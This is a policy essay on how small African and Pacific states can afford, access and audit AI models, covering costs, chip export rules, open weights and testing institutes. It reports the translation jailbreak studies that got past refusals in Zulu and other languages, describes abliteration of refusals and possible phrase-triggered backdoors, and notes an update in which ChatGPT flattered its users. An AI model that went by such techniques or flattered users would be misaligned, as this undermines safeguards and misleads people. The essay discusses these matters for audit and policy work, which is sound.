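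A ministry can easily afford eighty cents, but AI agents cost more because they resend their material at each step. The coding agent that Nguyen and colleagues recorded sent 24 prompts for one request. If each prompt held 50,000 tokens, the input alone would cost US$12 at Fable's price. If 100 officials each ran one such task every working day, the bill would reach US$300,000 a year, nearly a quarter of what Kiribati paid for all its international bandwidth in 2016. Discounts for repeated text would cut this considerably, as would a cheaper model.

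In 2025, the usual individual AI subscription cost US$20 a month, about a quarter of average income per head in Nigeria. Most people there will use free versions, which have tighter limits.

Payment is a further obstacle. EBANX, which sells an alternative to cards, quotes World Bank figures showing that only 10 per cent of South African adults have ever used a credit card. This exaggerates the problem because it leaves out the debit cards that many websites accept. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that OpenAI will block users whose payment method comes from a country not on its list. Someone with a Niuean card could presumably be refused even in Auckland.

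### Language

AI models perform worse in languages with little text online. Anthropic reports that its 2025 models scored around 90 per cent of their English result in Swahili and around 80 per cent in Yoruba on a translated general-knowledge exam. The exam has no Tongan or Tok Pisin version. Some languages also cost more to use because the software that divides text into tokens was built mostly on English and splits them into more tokens. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed that gap.

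A Microsoft research team led by Misra tried in 2025 to separate the effect of language from that of poverty. In countries where most people speak a language with little online text, they found about 20 per cent fewer AI users than income, internet access and population would predict. The estimate is for whole countries, so it does not distinguish an English-speaking civil servant in Port Moresby from a farmer who speaks only Tok Pisin. In most of the Pacific, government officials write in English, so language is probably only a small obstacle to using AI in their work.

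### American rules on chips

A state needs chips to run AI within its borders, and the best ones come from American companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration published an export rule that sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Who was in it | What they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Australia and New Zealand | Almost anything |
| 2 | Most countries, including every Pacific island state and most of Africa | Roughly 50,000 advanced chips per country up to 2027, with more for approved operators |
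| 3 | China and other countries under American arms embargoes, including Libya, Somalia and Sudan | Practically nothing |

Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per customer did not count towards the tier 2 limit. The rule would not have affected a ministry buying a few servers, and no project in the Pacific or sub-Saharan Africa was near the limit. The rule also required licences to send the weights of the strongest closed models abroad, but people could still use those models through an API.

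The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It objected, among other things, that the rule put dozens of friendly countries in a second tier. Most African and Pacific states went back to the older controls, under which they needed no licence, though Egypt did. For these states the rule mainly affected investors, who for four months had to allow for a limit that never applied.

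The United States then began promoting AI exports. An executive order of July 2025 asks groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips and data centres, data systems, models, security and applications. The Commerce Department selects some as priority packages, which can get federal loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The buyer does not have to assemble the parts, which helps a government with few engineers. But the buyer also gets every layer from one country's approved suppliers, so the deal covers more than a Chinese tied loan for a network and could be harder to leave.

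According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. An operator in Nairobi or Johannesburg that wants American chips must therefore consider who its tenants are. The rule will hardly matter in the Pacific, because nobody there runs a large AI data centre.

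### Computing at home

The best-known African project belongs to Cassava Technologies, which also has American government money behind it. In March 2025 Cassava said it would put 3,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa and then expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, with 12,000 chips in all over three to four years. The company expected to spend up to US$720 million:

US$720 million ÷ 12,000 = US$60,000 a chip

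This price includes more than the chip, which cost perhaps half as much. The five countries have about 500 million people, so the finished project would provide one chip for every 42,000 people. The project could serve universities, banks and ministries well, but it could not run a popular chatbot for everyone.

Electricity and cooling limit such projects as much as money does. Cruzes argues that a site without enough power or cooling cannot use the chips it buys. Above roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, ordinary air cooling becomes impractical and operators need liquid cooling. An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so three in one rack reach that limit. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, Cassava's 12,000 chips would need about 17 megawatts. Large African grids can supply that, but not always without interruption, and inference needs power around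 the clock. The same load could exceed a small island country's entire demand.

Local computing does not remove dependence on foreign suppliers. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) objects that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres and models to governments and so get to define what sovereignty means. It compares these deals with the concessions that American and British oil companies held in the Middle East, and recommends that governments measure how much technology and skill is actually transferred and track where their data goes. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies had to go where the oil was, while an AI data centre can go almost anywhere. This difference weakens a small buyer's position. Oil states could eventually nationalise something the companies needed, whereas a government that seized Nvidia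 chips would have hardware that ages quickly and depends on the supplier's software.

Small states might do better if they pooled demand and expertise. Yew and colleagues mention a 2024 AI handbook from Singapore and Rwanda that recommends this to a group of 108 small countries. Countries sharing a Pacific data centre would have to agree on priorities, as they would with a shared repair ship, and users would still reach the centre by undersea cable.

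### Open-weight models

The strongest open-weight models, which a ministry could run on its own computers, are Chinese. Moonshot, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and a month later it led the open-weight models in a survey by the researcher Sebastian Raschka. It is some months behind the best American models, but that gap matters little for a task like summarising a law.

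The memory needed is easy to estimate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters. Compressed to 4 bits each, they take up 500 GB, more than any single chip can hold. An eight-chip server has about 1,100 GB, which leaves room for long documents and several users at once. K3.1 Pro would need the same kind of server if it is a similar size, and more if it is larger.

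Such a server cost about US$300,000 in 2025, or US$75,000 a year over four years. Electricity adds another US$35,000 a year at 40 US cents a kilowatt-hour, a plausible price on an island that burns imported diesel. For the same US$110,000 a year, a ministry could have Fable 5 summarise 550 hundred-page laws every working day, and few small governments have that much to read. The server's total also excludes pay for an engineer to maintain it. Buying a server would rarely save money, so the reason to do it is control over access and confidentiality.

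Smaller models need less hardware. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, fits on a single chip with 80 GB of memory, and its smaller version runs on a good laptop with 16 GB. Both are weaker than Kimi, but they could draft letters and answer questions about a document during a cable break.

The cable does matter once, for the download. At 20 Gbit/s, the opening capacity of Tonga's first cable, 500 GB takes a little over three minutes. Over Kiribati's entire 2016 satellite capacity it would have taken more than seven hours, and on a 5 Mbit/s office line it takes nine days, though someone could also bring the data in on a disk.

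A state that relies on Chinese open weights depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish them, which American chip policy also affects. Unnamed sources told The Business Times in November 2026 that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing. Samoa's government could therefore get a weaker free model because of an American rule aimed at China, though it would keep any model it had already downloaded.

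### Who uses AI

Companies measure AI use by country in different ways, and their figures can be far apart.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product from anonymised records of activity on its own products, adjusted for the number of devices, its market share and internet access in each country. For the second half of 2025, it estimated 16.3 per cent worldwide, 24.7 per cent in richer countries and 14.1 per cent elsewhere. It estimated about 21 per cent for South Africa and about 9 per cent each for Kenya and Nigeria.

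A survey published by DataReportal in July 2025 gave almost the opposite picture of Kenya. It found that 42 per cent of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT in the past month, the highest share in the world. Much of the difference comes from the denominator, because fewer than half of Kenyans are online. If 45 per cent are, then

0.42 × 0.45 = 19 per cent

of the population would be using it, still twice Microsoft's estimate. Online survey panels tend to attract keen, urban internet users, which pushes their figure up. Microsoft sees computers better than the phones most Kenyans use, which may push its figure down. The truth is probably in between.

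Anthropic's index, which covers only Claude, divides a country's share of Claude conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. In a sample of a million conversations from August 2025, Australia scored 4.1, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Across countries, use was about 0.7 per cent higher for each 1 per cent of extra income per head.

Small Pacific states had too few people to appear in that index, because Anthropic left out countries with fewer than 200 conversations in its sample of one million. Tonga has roughly 60,000 of the world's 5.3 billion working-age people, so at average use it would account for about 11 of those conversations. To reach 200, Tongans would have needed to use Claude about 18 times as much per person as the world average. The highest rate was in Israel, at 7 times the average.

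### Do cables predict use?

No published study appears to have tested whether cable access predicts AI use once income, electricity and language are taken into account. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check on how much income leaves unexplained. Australia's income per head is about 65 times Nigeria's, so the general pattern predicts a difference in use of

65^0.7 = about 19 times

The actual difference was about 20-fold (4.1 ÷ 0.2), and income accounts for nearly all of it. Cables may still contribute, because richer countries usually have better ones and this method would attribute the cables' effect to income.

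Three African states with similar cables make a better comparison. The income and electricity figures are rounded from World Bank data.

| State | Undersea cables | Income per head | People with electricity | Using AI (Microsoft, late 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six or more | US$6,000 | Nearly 90% | About 21% |
| Kenya | Six or more | US$2,000 | About 75% | About 9% |
| Nigeria | Six or more | US$1,000 | About 60% | About 9% |

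Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all use English in government, have Equiano or 2Africa or both, and appear on the Claude and OpenAI lists. Cables therefore cannot explain why South Africans use AI more than twice as much as Kenyans and Nigerians. Income and electricity fit better, though not perfectly, since Kenya is ahead of Nigeria on both but level with it in AI use. Three countries are too few to separate the effect of income from that of electricity.

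The comparison does not show what happens to a state with no cable. Cariolle and colleagues found that extra bandwidth lowers mobile prices, so a first cable would probably bring more people online to use AI. Nauru would be a good place to measure this effect, because Claude had been available there for years when its cable went live on 24 June 2026. Measuring AI use before and after the cable would require usage data from the providers, since the country is too small for their published samples. The analysis would also have to account for Starlink and for the fact that Fable 5 was switched off on the day the cable opened.

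## 2026: who can audit the AI a state relies on

A government that can buy access to a strong AI model still needs to know whether the model gives its own officials and citizens safe and accurate answers. Auditors can check this at four depths, and fewer organisations can do the deeper audits.

| Depth of audit | What it can reveal | Who can do it today |
|---|---|---|
| Querying the model through its API | How the model answers the questions the tester thought of, on that day | Any customer in a supported country |
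| Testing with safeguards lowered | What the model could do for someone who got past its refusals and filters | For closed models, the developer, a few government institutes and chosen contractors; for open-weight models, anyone with the hardware |
| Reading logs and weights | What users really asked, which version answered, and something of how the model works inside | The developer; for open-weight models, whoever runs them |
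| Inspecting the data centre | Who can reach the machines, where data goes, and whether the tested model is the one in service | The operator, security auditors it hires, and the host country's authorities |

Testers want safeguards lowered because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model refuses every request for help breaking into a payment system, a tester using the API cannot tell whether it has the skill. If it does, someone may later find a way past the refusal.

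Logs matter most after something has gone wrong. A ministry that receives a complaint about a chatbot's pension advice needs the exact question, the exact answer and the model version that produced it. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that even full access to the model's weights may not reveal why it gave a particular answer.

Only an inspection of the building and its network would find faults like those in the Port Moresby data centre.

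### Who tests models before release

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023, from a taskforce that had started with £100 million. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute tests new models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' goodwill.

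That goodwill broke down in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A senior US official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first.

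The restriction ended after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share unreleased models with Britain. During the restriction, British testers could presumably still buy access to launched models, but they lost access to models before release, when developers can most easily fix what testers find.

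The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement with the companies. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The announcement does not mention model weights, although a classified test may require the company to install a copy of the model on government computers.

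European law is formally stronger, since the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code. Tran doubts that this will achieve much, because companies can delay or block disclosure by claiming trade secrecy with little evidence.

### Kenya, Eswatini and the Pacific

Kenya belongs to the international network of these government institutes. It was the only African country to join at the launch in San Francisco in November 2024, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. The other members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the name and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took over as coordinator,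 as its Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced.

Membership gives Kenya a say in testing methods, but each institute still has to arrange its own access to unreleased models with the companies. In February 2026 the network published practices its members broadly agreed on for automated tests, along with questions they had not settled, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

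On 22 September 2026, a Kenyan official and an Anthropic executive signed a joint declaration in New York that covers AI safety and evaluation, among other subjects. Kenyan law will govern any use of public data, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). The declaration is a framework, so a Kenyan agency that wanted to test models with lowered safeguards would have to negotiate that separately. Funding is also a difficulty, since most money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies (International Science Council, 2026). If Anthropic paid for Kenyan evaluations, the evaluators would depend financially on the company whose models they were testing.

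Kenya is also working with Australia, Britain and other governments on an AI safety declaration focused on children, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

Eswatini, a kingdom of about 1.2 million people in southern Africa, has the most explicit plan for a testing body. On 27 October 2026 its standards authority and AICE Africa, a partner, launched an AI safety and standards centre. Their proposed laboratory would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre's first task is to modernise the standards authority. It will offer certification only once it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. The partners announced no budget or staff numbers.

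Namibia's research commission opened a National AI Institute on 23 September, organised around four gaps that a national assessment had found (Whitehead, 2026, *Namibia Opens National AI Institute*). The institute does not appear to have published a test of a model yet. In the Pacific, Australia is the only member of the Pacific Islands Forum in the international network, and no island government is known to have a body that tests AI models.

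### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the text that the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Sierra Leone was the only African signatory, and no Pacific island state signed. The full list of signatories, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

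Developers promise to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Nobody has defined "qualified", and a company could fairly argue that a new laboratory in Mbabane does not meet the standard. On a strict reading, a developer that already works with the British and American institutes has nothing more to do. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the text was too weak.

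Small states could gain more from the signatories' less noticed commitment to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them. The signatories also recognised that the international network could make results more accessible to countries in different regions. A regulator in Freetown or Honiara could then at least see what others had tested. The text sets no deadline for the repository.

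### Why results in English do not carry over

The best-known experiments on safety in less common languages date from 2023. Yong, Menghini and Bach of Brown University took 520 harmful requests, machine-translated them and sent them to GPT-4. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English and 53 per cent in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani succeeded with 79 per cent of them, without needing to speak any of these languages.

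People who mean no harm are also affected. Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 315 unsafe prompts translated into nine languages. When no one tried to trick the models, they gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little online text, including Swahili, as in widely used ones.

OpenAI has since replaced both models, and newer ones very likely do better in Zulu and Swahili. But in 2025, when members of the international network, led by Singapore, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, with more than 6,000 translated prompts, the safeguards' effectiveness still varied by language and type of harm. The automated graders that testers use to save time also matched human reviewers better in some languages than in others.

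In 2024, Adelani and colleagues built IrokoBench, a set of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning questions that people translated into 17 African languages. The best open-weight model they tested, Gemma 2 27B, scored only 63 per cent as high as GPT-4o, the best closed model. Several larger models did better when the researchers first translated the questions into English, so part of the problem was the language rather than the subject.

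There is much less evidence on Pacific languages. In 2023 Robinson and colleagues tested ChatGPT on translation in about 200 languages, using a collection of sentences that includes Tok Pisin, Samoan and Fijian. ChatGPT did worse than conventional translation software in 84 per cent of the languages. The best-known safety studies leave out Pacific languages.

In Papua New Guinea, testers should check whether a model misreads Tok Pisin, which most of the country shares, by relying on English. Much of Tok Pisin's vocabulary comes from English, but the meanings have changed. *Kilim* usually means "hit" and *kilim i dai* means "kill", so a model that relied on the English meaning could mistake a woman's report of a beating for a report of a murder. Only someone who speaks Tok Pisin would reliably notice the mistake.

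Local conditions can also cause a model to make errors. Tran cites a classifier that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. It had learned to recognise the snow, and pictures taken in snow could not have revealed this. A chatbot that answers land questions well in countries with individual freehold might similarly give wrong answers in Vanuatu, where custom owners hold the land.

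### What 300 prompts can establish

Suppose a health ministry in Port Moresby wants to put a chatbot on its website. It takes a random sample of 300 Tok Pisin questions that people have sent to its clinics and puts them to the model through the API. Two nurses read the answers, and neither finds a harmful one.

If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance that all 300 are harmless is (1 − *p*)^300. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time is

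*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99 per cent

If the chatbot gives no harmful answers to about 300 test prompts, the ministry can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of harmful answers is below about 1 per cent. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of prompts.) If the chatbot later answers 1,000 questions a day, that result is still compatible with nearly ten harmful answers a day. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the ministry would need about 3,000 prompts without a single failure.

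If the nurses notice only four in five harmful answers, the limit rises to about 1.2 per cent. The limit also holds only if future questions resemble the sample, so it does not cover people who try to make the chatbot misbehave. Models generate text partly at random, so a question that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one later.

If 1 per cent of answers in English and 3 per cent in Tok Pisin were harmful, the ministry would need about 770 prompts in each language to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A test of 300 prompts in each would typically find three harmful answers in English and nine in Tok Pisin, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

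The computing is cheap. At Fable 5's launch price, with 200 tokens for each question and 1,000 for each answer, the 300 prompts would cost

(60,000 × US$10 + 300,000 × US$50) ÷ 1,000,000 = US$15.60

Reading the answers takes far more effort. At five minutes an answer, each nurse would spend 25 hours on the small test and 250 hours on the large one. An automated grader would save most of that time, but the ministry would first have to check it against the nurses, because such graders performed unevenly in the ten-language exercise.

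The ministry's results apply only to the version it tested. If the provider changes the model, a safety filter or its hidden instructions to the model without notice, those results no longer support any claim about the chatbot on the website. Even an update the developer has tested can cause problems. In April 2025 OpenAI ran its usual tests before updating the model behind ChatGPT. Within days, users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update.

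### What a state can write into a contract

A contract can fix some of these problems. Many providers already sell API access to dated versions of their models, which stay the same until the provider retires them. The table lists what else a ministry could ask for, with a rough judgement of its chances of getting each item.

| Clause | What it gives the ministry | Chance of getting it |
|---|---|---|
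| The tested version stays available for a year, with 90 days' notice of any change | Time to repeat the test before switching | Good for the model, poorer for filters |
| The ministry may try to provoke harmful answers and publish the results | Protection from standard terms, which often forbid attempts to defeat safeguards | Fair, if it agrees to report serious flaws privately first |
| The ministry can export its own questions and answers, with the version that produced each | Evidence for investigating complaints | Good |
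| The provider shares outside auditors' security reports | A substitute for inspecting the data centre | Good, under a duty of confidentiality |
| The provider reports security incidents within 48 hours | Early warning | Good for data breaches, poor for faults in the model's answers |
| The ministry may send its own inspectors | Direct evidence on equipment and staff access | Very poor |

American agencies obtained such terms from Google for the Pacific Light cable because the FCC could refuse a licence. A ministry's only leverage is that it can buy from someone else, so several Pacific governments negotiating together would do better than one. Vanuatu can also ask Australia for technical advice under the Nakamal Agreement if the contract counts as critical infrastructure.

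No contract covers the people who use a chatbot on their own. *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (Zable and Verhulst, 2026) reports on discussions among 19 data specialists, who noted that citizens increasingly ask AI systems about public services instead of consulting official sources. When the answers are wrong, the institution concerned has little ability to see or correct them. A government can still ask the popular chatbots common questions every month and publish the errors it finds.

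### What open weights make possible

With an open-weight model, a state can do much of this without anyone's permission. It can keep one version as long as it likes, so no provider can change the model after a test. The ministry holds the logs. Its testers can also weaken the safeguards, by retraining the model or by "abliteration", an edit to the weights that removes the model's tendency to refuse requests. The Paris Call treats abliteration as a risk, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same.

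Britain's AI Security Institute found in its own tests that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. These results also apply to a copy running in Apia or Accra as long as nobody has altered it, which can be checked by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the published one.

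A ministry that downloads a model's weights needs the hardware to run the model and someone who can maintain it, and it becomes responsible for the safeguards. The weights do not reveal what data the developer trained the model on. A developer could in principle have trained it to misbehave only when it sees a particular phrase, and a test of 300 ordinary questions in Tok Pisin would almost certainly miss that.

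### Could small states rely on audits done elsewhere?

A country with a handful of network engineers has strong reason to rely on others to test AI models. Tuvalu and Britain can use the same model, so if British testers find that it helps people build weapons, Tuvalu gains nothing by repeating the test. Those tests need rare specialists and access that no small state is likely to get. When a developer fixes a flaw the British institute found, users everywhere benefit. Large governments also share the work. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information on risks, explore staff exchanges and coordinate evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

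The objection to relying on those audits is that they address other countries' concerns. CAISI concentrates on American national security and, in NIST's words, "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Nobody in London or Washington is checking whether a chatbot answering in Tok Pisin gives a mother in Goroka the right dose of malaria medicine for her child. Many findings also stay private, and some are classified. The events of September showed that even a close ally's testers can lose their early access at the White House's request. States that rely on those testers would then lose it too.

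Tran argues that because nobody can fully explain how a model works internally, authority passes to those who certify and audit it. Tran's examples of states that benefit are India, Singapore and South Korea, which have the technical capacity that Tonga and Eswatini lack.

The reply holds for language and local accuracy but not for dangerous capabilities, so it makes sense for a small state to accept foreign results on hacking and weapons, press for their publication, and spend its own money on questions that only its own people can judge. Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could share much of that effort, because Tok Pisin, Solomons Pijin and Bislama are closely related. Their health ministries could write one set of questions, adapt it for each language and rerun it on every new version of an AI model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes already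 use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so the three governments would not have to write their own.
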